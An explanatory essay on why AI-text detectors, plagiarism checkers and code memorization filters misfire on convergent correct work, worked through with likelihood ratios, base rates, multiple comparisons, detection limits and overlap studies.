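# Why AI detectors, plagiarism tools and memorization filters misfire when correct work looks alike

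## What the checks measure and when correct work looks alike

Provenance checks are programs that estimate where text or code came from. Teachers use them to look for plagiarism and AI-written essays, journal editors to look for recycled material, and software companies to look for code that an AI assistant may have reproduced from someone else's project. Most of these programs compare the item with something else and treat similarity as a sign of origin. That inference is reasonable when a task leaves its author many choices, since two people rarely make the same long series of choices. It weakens when the task leaves few, because people and language models then produce nearly the same words without copying.

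Three pieces of work will serve as examples throughout. Take it as given that nobody copied any of them.

A learner of English writes a short essay about public transport in her town. She is at B1, the intermediate level on the Council of Europe's scale, where a writer can produce "straightforward connected text" on familiar topics. She writes short sentences and uses adjectives that everybody learns early, such as "important", "cheap" and "comfortable". Her teacher runs the essay through an AI-text detector, which scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text, and the detector flags it.

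FizzBuzz is a beginner's programming exercise: count from 1 to 100, but print "Fizz" in place of multiples of three, "Buzz" in place of multiples of five, and "FizzBuzz" in place of multiples of both. A programmer who types the function's name and accepts the completion from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, sees a notice that the code matches public repositories (online project folders). The match is so dependable that GitHub, in its documentation, tells users to type `function fizzBuzz()` to confirm that the matching feature is working.

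A chemist writes a methods paragraph for a journal article. It begins "The solution was washed three times with deionized water" and ends "A p value <0.05 was considered significant." Both sentences are in *Describing methods*, a list of stock phrases in the University of Manchester's Academic Phrasebank. The journal's plagiarism checker highlights most of the paragraph.

### What each check compares

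An AI-text detector compares a text with a typical style. According to the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, the most common methods are to look for known patterns in the output of language models, and to train a classifier on a large collection of human and machine texts until it can separate them. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a classifier trained on pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by a machine. OpenAI withdrew it within six months because its accuracy was low. These methods don't give the teacher a source document to check. The learner's score means only that her prose resembles what models tend to produce. It isn't surprising that a human essay would, since models learned to write from human prose.

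"Plagiarism checker" usually means a text-matching tool, which compares a submission with stored documents. Turnitin searches billions of web pages, a worldwide store of earlier student papers, and thousands of periodicals and journals. iThenticate is a similar tool for publishers. Crossref's *Understanding your Similarity Report* explains that its score is the number of matching words divided by the total number of words. If 90 of the 150 words in the chemist's paragraph fall inside matched passages, the paragraph scores 60%. The editor can open and read each matched passage, which is an advantage over a detector that gives only a number. But the percentage depends on the editor's settings. iThenticate's *Using filters and exclusion settings in the classic report* describes an option to exclude methods sections, which changes the score for the same manuscript.

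A memorization filter compares a language model's output with the model's training data, or with a body of public text or code, and flags or blocks whatever matches. Copilot's filter looks up stretches of about 150 characters in an index of the public code on GitHub. This works much like text matching, but here the model, not a person, is suspected of regurgitation, which means reproducing stored training text instead of composing the same words afresh. The FizzBuzz notice shows that near-identical code exists in certain public files, a match that either regurgitation or fresh composition would produce.

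A watermark test looks for a signal that the model's operator planted on purpose, not for resemblance to a document or a style. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme that works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. Before the model produces each token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random division of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then tilts the model's choice toward green. Anyone who can reconstruct the lists can count the green tokens afterwards. If the lists are equal in size, a person who doesn't know them will pick green tokens about half the time, and the watermarked model will pick them far more often. Even if the learner wrote like the blandest chatbot, she would have no tendency to pick green tokens. Predictable text mainly makes watermarked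 output harder to detect, because the operator can't plant a signal where only one word will do.

### From a score to a flag

All four checks flag an item when its score is above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that get flagged. It differs from the share of flags that are mistaken, which can be much larger. With a higher threshold, the checks flag less innocent work but miss more copied or machine-written work. OpenAI chose to limit false positives, so its classifier marked a text as likely AI-written only when its confidence was very high.

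The operator of a watermark can calculate its false positive rate in advance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure how many standard deviations the count of green tokens is above the expected count. With a threshold of 4, a text whose author knew nothing of the lists has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being flagged. The shortest text that can reach the threshold is 16 tokens long, all of them green.

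No such calculation is available for the learner or the chemist, because it relies on the watermark's operator having drawn the lists at random, and the habits of English learners and the phrases of chemists don't come from a random draw. Someone has to measure how often honest essays look machine-made and how much honest methods sections overlap, and the results for one kind of writing may not hold for another. This is one good reason for Crossref's advice that journals should not automatically reject manuscripts that score above a set similarity threshold.

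### Putting numbers on predictability

Text that "leaves little freedom" can be defined exactly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" and "clear" are likely continuations and "refrigerator" is not. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

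Long texts come out less probable than short ones simply because they are long. Perplexity corrects for this. For a text of $N$ tokens with probability $P$,

$$\text{perplexity} = P^{-1/N}.$$

The result is roughly the number of equally likely options that the model had at each step. Low perplexity means predictable text.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three words: red, green and blue. The test text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 assigns the text a probability of $(1/3)^5$, so the perplexity is exactly 3. Another model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. It assigns the text a probability of $0.8^4 \times 0.1 = 0.04096$, and the perplexity drops to 1.89 because red is now the obvious guess, even though the language still has three words. A detector that relies on perplexity keeps the model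 fixed and varies the text. Under the second model, "blue green blue green blue" has a probability of $0.1^5$ and a perplexity of 10. The learner's essay is much closer to the first text, because its words are easy to predict.

Perplexity is measured on a text that already exists, while entropy measures, in bits, how much choice there was before it was written. A choice among eight equally likely options carries 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. Suppose the options are eight horses in a race, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four. Jurafsky and Martin calculate the entropy as 2 bits, the same as for four evenly matched horses. The uneven probabilities halve the effective number of choices, although all eight horses can still win.

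Entropy can be low for a single token or for a whole task. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a line of code that sums an array, `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`. Because the first few tokens largely determine the rest, they conclude that a person and a machine would complete it in much the same way, so there is no way to tell the two apart.

### Where convergent output comes from

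Convergent output is text or code that independent authors (here including language models) produce in nearly the same form because the task, the genre or the need to be correct leaves few alternatives. It helps to know which of these causes applies, because some leave authors more freedom than others.

Correctness limits variation the most. OpenAI's example was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers. Nobody can tell whether a person or a machine wrote it, since the right answer is always the same. FizzBuzz allows a little more variation. Its printed output is fixed, but the code can vary, and the sample logs in GitHub's documentation contain two designs. One starts with an empty string and adds "Fizz" where it applies. The other tests first for multiples of both three and five, then handles the remaining cases. Suppose a programmer faces five such either-or decisions, all evenly balanced.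 That makes 5 bits, or 32 possible programs, so in a class of 33 students at least two must hand in the same one. Real preferences are uneven, so the true number of bits is lower and duplicates are more common.

Convention leads most people to choose the same option even when others would work. Projects that use React, a widely used library for building web pages, commonly contain the line `const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it appears word for word in thousands of files because it is the conventional form, not because it is the only one. A programmer could give the variable another name without breaking anything, but hardly anyone does. In methods sections, both convention and a limited choice of wording lead to similar text. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, considers similar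 or identical phrases "not unusual" where there are limited ways to describe a method. Science Editor (2023) reports best practices from the Text Recycling Research Project, under which authors should reuse their own text where accurate communication needs consistent language. A chemist who rewords a standard washing step for variety may leave readers wondering whether the procedure changed.

The learner's essay resembles other work for another reason. She has fewer words and constructions to choose from than a fluent writer, and she sensibly keeps to those she trusts. Fluent writers also rely on familiar wording. Academic Phrasebank builds on the linguistic finding that people acquire, store and retrieve much of their language as ready-made phrases.

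Many people learn the same phrases from shared teaching. Writing Point, a writing centre at Charles University in Prague, advises students to collect generic phrases from articles in their field and says they can paste these into their own work without risk of plagiarism. John Morley, who created the Phrasebank, takes the same view of its entries, which he designed mainly for non-native speakers of English. In a survey that informed the Phrasebank's guidance, academics were comfortable with reused phrases of up to about nine words, provided the construction was not original to somebody else. But two permitted phrases can easily appear side by side, and a text-matching tool may then highlight them as one continuous match of fifteen words.

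Templates are an unusual case because the shared words do have a common source. Two laboratories that fill in the same ethics form will produce matching paragraphs because both copied from the form, as they were supposed to, without copying from each other. Turnitin's *Excluding text from the Similarity Report* describes an option that lets a user mark a passage as "Instructions or template material" and remove it from the comparison.

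### Three questions behind one score

A flag tends to merge three questions: whether two items are alike, whether one derives from the other, and whether anyone did anything wrong. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991) shows the difference between likeness, copying and infringement. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist, which compiled directories for larger areas, asked to license the listings, was refused and used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Identical listings alone are poor evidence of copying, since any competent compiler would print the same name, town and number for the same person. But four of the 1,309 were fictitious entries that Rural had planted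 to detect copying, much as a watermark does. Feist could not have found those four subscribers through independent research, so they showed that it had copied from Rural. Rural still lost, because the Court held that the listings were facts without the originality that copyright requires, so copying them was not infringement.

The Court also described the opposite case, in which two poets who know nothing of each other compose identical poems. Each can hold a copyright because neither copied the other. Even copied text can be acceptable. Under COPE's guidance, overlap in a methods section may be entirely appropriate when an author refers to an earlier method and cites the original article. Plagiarism can also occur without matching text. A student who translates a foreign article and submits it as original work has plagiarised, but a search for matching English passages may find nothing.

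Companies differ in how accurately they describe what their checks measure. Turnitin states that it does not check for plagiarism and that the text it highlights can include common phrases. GitHub is less careful. It describes its feature as linking suggestions to "their original public sources", which assumes the suggestions were derived from those sources, when the filter has found only that they are similar. One of its sample logs for FizzBuzz lists two repositories, one under the open-source licence GPL-3.0 and one with no licence that the tool could identify. They can hardly both be the original source, and quite possibly neither is.

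AI-text detectors make the strongest claim of these tools, because they measure style but use labels about origin, such as "likely AI-written". Even if the label is correct, the teacher still has to find out how the student used AI and whether the course allows it. The University of Kentucky's CELT points out that a detector cannot distinguish a paragraph that a model generated from one that a student drafted and then asked a model to tidy up.

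## How much a match can prove

A programming teacher finds a worked solution to one of her exercises online and compares each student's submission with it. A match is evidence of copying only to the extent that independent work would rarely produce one. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{match if copied})}{P(\text{match if independent})}$$

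The top number in the ratio, the chance of a match if the work was copied, is usually close to 1, because a copy matches its original unless the copier disguises it. The bottom number, the chance of a match if the work was done independently, depends on the task. For a correct list of the first 1,000 primes, both numbers are 1, so the ratio is 1 and a match is no evidence of copying. If one independent student in four would write the same program as the online solution, the ratio is about 4.

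To get from this ratio to the probability that a student copied, the teacher also needs the base rate, the share of all submissions that really are copies. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The prior odds are the odds of copying before the teacher looks at the match, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. With a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 99, which is a probability of 4/103, or just under 4%. Counting gives the same result. Among 10,000 submissions, 100 are copies and all of them match. Of the 9,900 independent ones, a quarter, or 2,475, also match. If the teacher accused every student whose program matched, 96% of her accusations would be false.

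The same rule applies to a flag from an AI-text detector. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and 5% of human ones, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 19. If 1% of essays are AI-generated, only 16% of the flagged essays are. If half of all essays are AI-generated, the figure is 95%, although the detector is exactly the same. The error rates of real detectors are a matter for measurement, but any of them can go into this table:

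| Likelihood ratio | Probability of copying or AI use if the base rate is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 31% | 80% |
| 19 | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The last row shows that, at a base rate of 1%, a student who matches has a 9% chance of being innocent, even if only one independent author in 1,000 would match. Treating that 1-in-1,000 match rate as the chance of innocence is a common mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. *The rarity of DNA profiles* (Weir, 2007) quotes an example about the O.J. Simpson case, a statement that the odds were "billions to one" that the blood at the scene was not Simpson's.

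Courts can avoid the fallacy by having the forensic expert supply the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supply the prior odds, as in the approach described in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025). The company that sells a detector is in the expert's position. It may know how often its product flags innocent essays, but it can't know how common cheating is in a particular class. The teacher can only estimate that roughly, but she can try several base rates. If she would make different decisions at 1% and 10%, the flag alone isn't enough to decide the case.

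She can also look for more evidence, using the posterior odds from the first piece as the prior odds for the second. Suppose the matching program also contains a pointless variable that one in 500 students working independently would include. Multiplying the odds of 4 to 99 by 500 gives 2,000 to 99, or a probability of about 95%. But multiplying ratios is valid only if innocent students who match on one piece of evidence are no more likely than others to match on the next. Two detectors that both look for low perplexity don't meet this condition. The learner's plain essay about public transport would probably set off both for the same reason, so multiplying 19 by 19 would greatly overstate the case against her.

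### Fifty free choices

Now suppose the author of a passage had to make 50 choices, each between two equally attractive options, with no choice affecting another. An independent author would agree on all 50 with a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion. Even at a base rate of 1%, a complete match puts the odds at about 11 trillion to one in favour of copying, so the base rate hardly matters. The match still leaves open who copied from whom, and whether both authors used a common source such as a template.

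Few real passages offer 50 choices as free as these. Suppose that at each point nine authors in ten prefer the same option, and that both texts contain the popular option throughout. An author working independently would then match the other text with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 1 in 194, and the posterior probability of copying drops to 66%. Choices can also depend on each other. Once a programmer picks a design for FizzBuzz, much of the remaining code is settled. If the 50 even choices reduce to ten independent ones, the likelihood ratio is 1,024 and the posterior is 91%.

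Matches on unpopular choices are much stronger evidence of copying than matches on popular ones. If two texts share three choices that only one author in ten would each make, the likelihood ratio is 1,000. This is why the four fictitious listings in Feist's directory were better evidence of copying than the other 1,305 identical listings.

Small dependencies also add up. Forensic geneticists compare DNA at a fixed set of locations, or loci. Weir calculates that two unrelated people have about a 2 in a quadrillion chance of matching at all 13 commonly used loci, assuming no shared ancestry within the population. With a cautious allowance for shared ancestry, the chance of a match at the first locus in his list rises only from 0.075 to 0.089, but the chance of matching at all 13 rises tenfold. Students on the same course have something like a shared ancestry in their lecturer and textbook.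 A phrase from a lecture handout may be rare in English but common in that class, so the teacher needs to know how common it is in the class.

### Counting the comparisons

So far the teacher has compared each submission with one document. Suppose she instead compares every pair of submissions in a class of 200, which takes 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 comparisons. If two independent submissions have a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching, she should expect about 20 matching pairs even if nobody copied.

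Comparing many pairs makes a coincidental match more likely, which is known as the multiple-comparisons problem. The best-known example is the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is over 50%, because 23 people make 253 pairs. The same effect explains a seemingly anomalous match in an Arizona database of 65,493 DNA profiles, where two people matched at nine loci. The profile they shared had an estimated probability of 1 in 754 million, but the database contains over two billion pairs, and Weir puts the chance of at least one such match at about 94%.

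The odds rule still works if the prior odds refer to pairs. Suppose two of the 200 students each copied from a classmate, making two guilty pairs among 19,900, a base rate of about 0.01%. The matches would include those two pairs and about 20 innocent ones, so roughly 9% of the matching pairs would involve copying. The same one-in-a-thousand match would make copying much more probable if the teacher had already suspected one particular pair, perhaps because she saw them exchange files, and had compared only their work. To keep the expected number of innocent matches in the whole class below 0.1, she would need a match on at least 18 free two-way choices.

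A single match can involve many comparisons that are easy to overlook. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) studies examiners who try to match a cut wire to the tool that cut it. The examiner slides the wire along a test cut until the scratches line up, and each position could match by chance. Even a simple case involves at least 15 comparisons. If the false-match rate is 1 in 1,000 per comparison, 1,000 independent comparisons have a 63% chance of producing at least one false match. A similar problem arises when a text-matching tool checks an essay passage by passage against billions of pages.

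GitHub Copilot's matching notice also relies on a very large search. GitHub had 395 million public repositories in 2025, according to FAUN.dev's *AI takes over GitHub*. If the filter covered all of them, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an independently written copy of a certain short function, the search would find about 395 coincidental matches. A match would be practically certain whether or not the model had regurgitated the function, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Even if the chance per repository were 1 in 395 million, the probability of at least one coincidence would be 63% and the ratio only about 1.6.

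If a passage has 50 free two-way choices, the chance that any of 395 million independent repositories contains it is about 1 in 2.8 million, so a match is still very strong evidence that the passage was not written from scratch. Many repositories are copies of others, so the true number of independent chances is smaller than 395 million. This makes a match somewhat stronger evidence of regurgitation, but not enough for a match on FizzBuzz to show it.

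Forensic scientists have argued for two decades about how to weigh a DNA match when the police found the suspect by searching a database. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) derives one answer, dividing the likelihood ratio by the number of profiles in the database. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* describes the prevalent view as nearly the opposite: a search tends to strengthen the case against a matching suspect. One reason is that the search also rules out the people in the database who didn't match.

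The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two sides start from different prior odds. Dividing the ratio is correct when the question is whether the source is anywhere in the database. If the question is whether one named person is the source, the ratio needs no division, but that person's prior probability is only a small share of the probability for the whole database. Both methods give the same posterior if every profile was equally likely beforehand. A company that wants to know whether its assistant regurgitated anything is asking about the whole index, so it should allow for the size of the search. The argument from ruling out other candidates is weak when thousands of files match.

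Vanderplas and colleagues recommend that examiners report how many items they searched and how many results came back. The same two numbers would be useful next to any similarity score or code match.

### A limit on every detector

For an AI-text detector, the overlap between human and machine writing corresponds to the chance of a coincidental match. The usual measure is total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if people and the model produce every possible text with the same probability, and 1 if no text can come from both.

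Suppose a question has four acceptable answers. People give them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model gives them 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. The differences are 20, 10, 10 and 0 percentage points. The total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, or 0.2. It is also the largest possible gap between the shares of machine and human answers that a rule flags. For example, a rule that flags the first answer catches 60% of the model's answers and 40% of people's. If the two sources are equally common, this rule is wrong 40% of the time. Schnell shows that no detector can have an average error below $\frac{1}{2}(1-\text{TV})$, which is also 40% here.

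A detector that gives each text a numerical score can be used at many thresholds. Researchers often summarise its performance across all of them as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of machine texts caught against the false positive rate. The area equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

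In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that holds for any detector, however sophisticated:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

At every threshold, the share of machine texts caught can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. The formula is the area under that limit. For a TV of 0.2, it gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best possible detector may score lower, because it might not reach the limit at every threshold. In the example with four answers, its AUROC is 0.615.

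The ceiling also limits how much a flag can prove. If the total variation distance between human and machine texts is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of machine texts. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then at most 21, so if 1% of all texts are machine-written, the probability that a flagged text is machine-written stays below 18%.

### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that this limit is too pessimistic because it applies to a single sample. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have a TV of 0.1, and one toss is weak evidence of which is which. After 300 tosses the biased coin should have about 180 heads, a total that a fair coin reaches in fewer than one in a thousand runs of 300 tosses. In the same way, a detector given many independent samples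 from one source can add up small differences. If $\delta$ is the TV for one sample, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to $1/\delta^2$. When $\delta$ is a tenth as large, the detector needs a hundred times as many samples, but for any $\delta$ above zero some finite number is enough.

Their experiments used news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and machine-written versions of both. A simple classifier improved from an AUROC of 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. Detectors trained by OpenAI improved from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the samples grew longer or more numerous. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. Their estimate of the best possible detector's AUROC is less convincing. They based it on the frequencies of word sequences, and it rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences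 of six. In a collection of 500 passages, most six-word sequences occur only once, so even two sets of human articles would seem to have little in common.

The reply holds when people and the model differ a little and each additional sample contains some of that difference. It fails when the task forces both to produce the same output, since $\delta$ is then zero. For example, a thousand correct lists of prime numbers are no easier to attribute than one. Chakraborty and colleagues make an exception for this case, where the human and machine distributions are indistinguishable everywhere. Their experiments used news articles, which are far from that exception, so they provide little evidence about short functions or standard laboratory procedures.

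Many tasks fall in between, and for these, word count is a poor guide to how much evidence there is. Five more standard washing steps in the chemist's methods paragraph would give a detector almost no new evidence. Schnell points out more generally that extra text can't harm an ideal detector but may not help it. Dependence between sentences has a similar effect. In a second theorem, Chakraborty and colleagues allow sentences on the same topic to resemble each other, which raises the number of samples required.

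Longer texts can still help a great deal when the possible sources really differ. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tests whether a text came from a particular language model. It proves that if the possible sources are distinguishable, the rates of false positives and false negatives both shrink exponentially with the length of the text, even though each token depends on all the earlier ones. In its experiments, performance levelled off at 30 to 150 tokens. It advises teachers to set assignments that require examples, descriptions or reasoning. This is better than asking for longer essays because it gives students more room to differ from a model.

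Getting more samples may also be impossible. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that an investigator can prompt a suspected chatbot account repeatedly. A teacher, however, usually has one essay, and Garland (2026) observes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that the sample-size theorem offers no useful guarantee with one document and a small $\delta$.

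### Whose writing, and on which task

All these formulas need a distribution of human writing, and no single distribution fits every writer. A novelist and a B1 language learner choose words very differently, and the same person has more freedom in a diary than in a lab report. How much a flag can prove depends on how far the model's distribution is from that of similar writers doing the same task.

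An average can hide the students at risk. Suppose that on some assignment, 90% of students have a total variation distance (TV) of 0.9 from the model's output, and the other 10% have a TV of 0.05. The average TV is about 0.82, for which the formula allows an AUROC of up to 0.98. For the 10% who write most like the model, it allows at most 0.55.

Garland works out how this affects false accusations. If a detector catches 80% of AI-generated essays, its false positive rate for students with a TV of at most 0.05 must be at least 75%, because the two rates can differ by no more than the TV. If these students are a tenth of the population, they alone raise the overall false positive rate to at least 7.5%, or about 750 false flags at a university where 10,000 students each submit one honest essay. If the university capped the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector would catch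 at most 6% of AI-generated essays. Nobody has measured how many students write this much like a model, so these figures illustrate the trade-off rather than predict the result at any real university.

More text can even make matters worse if the detector uses the wrong comparison group. Suppose the learner writes ten essays herself, and each is three times as probable under the model as under average human writing. A detector that multiplies the ratios gets $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of AI. The sample-size theorem assumes that the detector compares the model with the writer's true distribution, but this detector uses average human writing instead. Earlier essays she wrote under supervision would be a much better comparison.

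The task can matter as much as the writer. Garland expects a 500-word summary of a set article to increase the overlap between student and model writing, because it restricts both, while a question about personal experience should reduce it for most students. A detector could therefore be adequate for one assignment and useless for the next in the same course. Forensic text comparison already has a rule for this. According to *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, a test of a method should reproduce the conditions of the case and use data relevant to it. Testing a detector on news articles meets neither requirement when the case is an intermediate learner's essay about buses.

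## Measuring how much independent work overlaps

The likelihood ratios so far used assumed figures, such as one independent student in four writing the same program as the online solution. Measuring the actual rate requires collecting work whose authors did not copy and counting how often it matches anyway. This rate is the independent baseline, the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

### Where to find independent work

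Work older than the suspected source is useful for comparison because it can't have been copied from that source. Its weakness is that conventions change. React came out in 2013, so its conventional `createRoot` line would have a match rate of zero in a collection of code from 2010. An investigator who relied on that collection would mistake a standard line for evidence of copying.

Other people's attempts at the same task can serve as a baseline because they share the conventions of the day. But those people may also have copied from the suspected source, each other or a chatbot. Copies in the baseline make copying look normal. Results also depend on which people and answers are chosen. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares models' answers with a human baseline. Replacing one set of approved answers with another set for the same questions changed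 the scale of the similarity values and reversed the order of two models in the ranking, although the main conclusions held.

A language model that never saw the suspected source can easily produce thousands of attempts, and researchers sometimes train a reference model for this purpose. Making sure the model never saw the text is difficult, and deleting every exact match from the training data may not be enough. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on any of its n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens.

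Overlap can also come from text in the prompt. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), models wrote research papers from only the title and abstract of a published one. The researchers then searched for shared runs of 8 and 13 words, ignoring any that also occurred in the abstract. Papers by the model GPT-4o still overlapped slightly more with their sources, probably because the filter missed near-copies of the abstract that differed in line breaks and hyphenation.

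To estimate how much overlap occurs by chance, the same study compared each generated paper with a different published paper from the same collection. This baseline is easy to compute, since any collection is full of mismatched pairs, but it is probably too low. Two papers on the same subject share technical terms and names of datasets, in addition to the genre phrases that papers on different subjects share.

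### Language models against people

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) uses people's attempts at the same tasks as a baseline for models. The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 ordinary requests covering 15 tasks, from short stories to tutorials and recommendation letters. Companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers searched for the models' answers in 10 terabytes of web text gathered up to March 2022 instead.

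A match was a string of at least 50 characters that appeared verbatim in the web text. An answer's overlap rate was the share of its characters inside such matches. If part of a matching string was already in the prompt, the researchers subtracted that part from the string's length, so that repeating the prompt did not count as overlap.

The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 to just over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. For three of the tasks, the researchers also collected human writing: 1,000 stories and 1,000 plain-language explanations from Reddit forums, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. All of it dated from May 2024 or later, so it could not be in the web text. The human median was zero on all three tasks, so at least half of the human texts contained no match. The models' medians were as high as 7.5%. Only the GPT models also had a median of zero,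 and only on creative tasks.

Expository writing had 3 to 10 times the overlap of creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. A threshold that suits short stories would therefore flag many ordinary encyclopedia entries. Many of the matching strings were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Matching strings were also more predictable than the rest, with a median perplexity of 282 compared with 370.

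However, genre can't explain why models overlap more than people on the same task. Aerni and colleagues looked for memorization by asking models for news articles about real events from before and after their training data ended. Overlap was nearly twice as high for the earlier events. This is limited evidence of memorization, because the web text used to measure overlap covered many of the earlier events and none of the later ones. A human reporter who copied nothing might also match more often on the earlier events by using the same names and quotations.

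Very long matches are better evidence. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, which is far too long for a coincidence. Such cases were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

In another experiment, the researchers told the models to write text that nobody could find online. The average overlap of Meta's Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16% to around 6%, so the task didn't require most of the matching words. The drop doesn't prove memorization, since a person who tried to avoid clichés would also match less.

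Convergence therefore explains some, but not all, of the overlap in model output. The rest is harder to estimate because models write tidy, standard prose, while the Reddit users they were compared with write casually, and a single typo breaks an exact match. There was also no human baseline for encyclopedia articles, and professional encyclopedia writers might well overlap more than Reddit users do.

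The film reviews show how copying can distort a baseline. Their median overlap was zero, but their average was above 7%, higher than some models' overall average. Aerni and colleagues attribute the high average to plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, they found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews on other websites. If every review counts equally, those 135 can account for only about 3 of the 7 percentage points. Partly copied reviews or the stock phrases of film criticism must account for the rest.

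Suppose an editor receives a new review with an overlap of 85%. In the baseline as collected, 135 of 4,388 reviews (3.1%) score 80% or more, so the likelihood ratio for such a score is at most about 32. Without the 122 known copies, only 13 of 4,266 reviews score that high, and the ratio can be as large as 328. Leaving the copies in makes the evidence look ten times weaker. But the editor should remove a review from the baseline only after finding the source it was copied from, because removing every high-scoring review would guarantee a low baseline.

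These percentages are for 2024 models and may not hold for current ones. The closest newer work, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), checked three open models, including OLMo 3 32B, against their complete training data rather than a stand-in. The models' longest match averaged 13 to 18 tokens when they continued everyday sentences and 25 to 32 when they continued the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models reproduced at least as much as when continuing a training document in three of the four pairings of model and data. Most of the text reproduced without a prompt was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. Because the study compared kinds of prompt rather than models and people, it doesn't update the human comparison.

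### How much code repeats

In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (2010), Gabel and Su asked how much of a program someone could assemble by pasting in pieces of existing code. They took 6,000 open-source projects with 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java. They slid a window of fixed length along each project's tokens, which are the names, keywords, numbers and symbols in the code, and marked the tokens in the window as redundant if the same sequence occurred in another project. A typical line has about six tokens. They ignored identical files and files with the same name to keep wholesale copying out of the results.

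They did this twice, first with the exact text and then with placeholders for the names that programmers make up, so that a loop using `total` could match one using `sum`. The table gives the share of redundant tokens in the median project in each case.

| Length of match | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about one line) | 63.3% / 98.3% | 54.5% / 97.9% | 69.5% / 98.2% |
| 20 tokens | 7.8% / 59.5% | 3.2% / 48.1% | 9.6% / 72.2% |
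| 35 tokens | 4.1% / 14.8% | 0.9% / 9.8% | 3.9% / 23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 2.0% / 4.5% | 0.1% / 1.6% | 1.8% / 4.9% |
| 120 tokens | 1.4% / 2.7% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 1.3% / 2.6% |

So almost every line of code already exists somewhere, apart from the names. The line that sums an array, `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i];`, has 20 tokens. At that length, most Java code has a match if names are ignored, but less than a tenth does if the names must match too. Much of the evidence in a short match therefore comes from the names. By 77 tokens both figures are low, and Gabel and Su suggest that most of the remaining matches are deliberate copies.

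These figures come from a search of 420 million lines, so the chance that two particular programs match is much lower. The figures also depend on the size of the collection. As Gabel and Su enlarged it, the share of redundant tokens in one project kept rising, though more and more slowly. The figures are also averages over whole projects, which contain code that is much less constrained by its task than FizzBuzz is.

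Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured how predictable English and code are. They trained simple language models on nine tenths of a collection and tested them on the rest. They reported cross-entropy, the average number of bits of surprise per token, which is the base-2 logarithm of perplexity. English scored just under 8 bits, equivalent to about 250 equally likely options for each word. Some Java projects scored below 2 bits, equivalent to fewer than four options per token.

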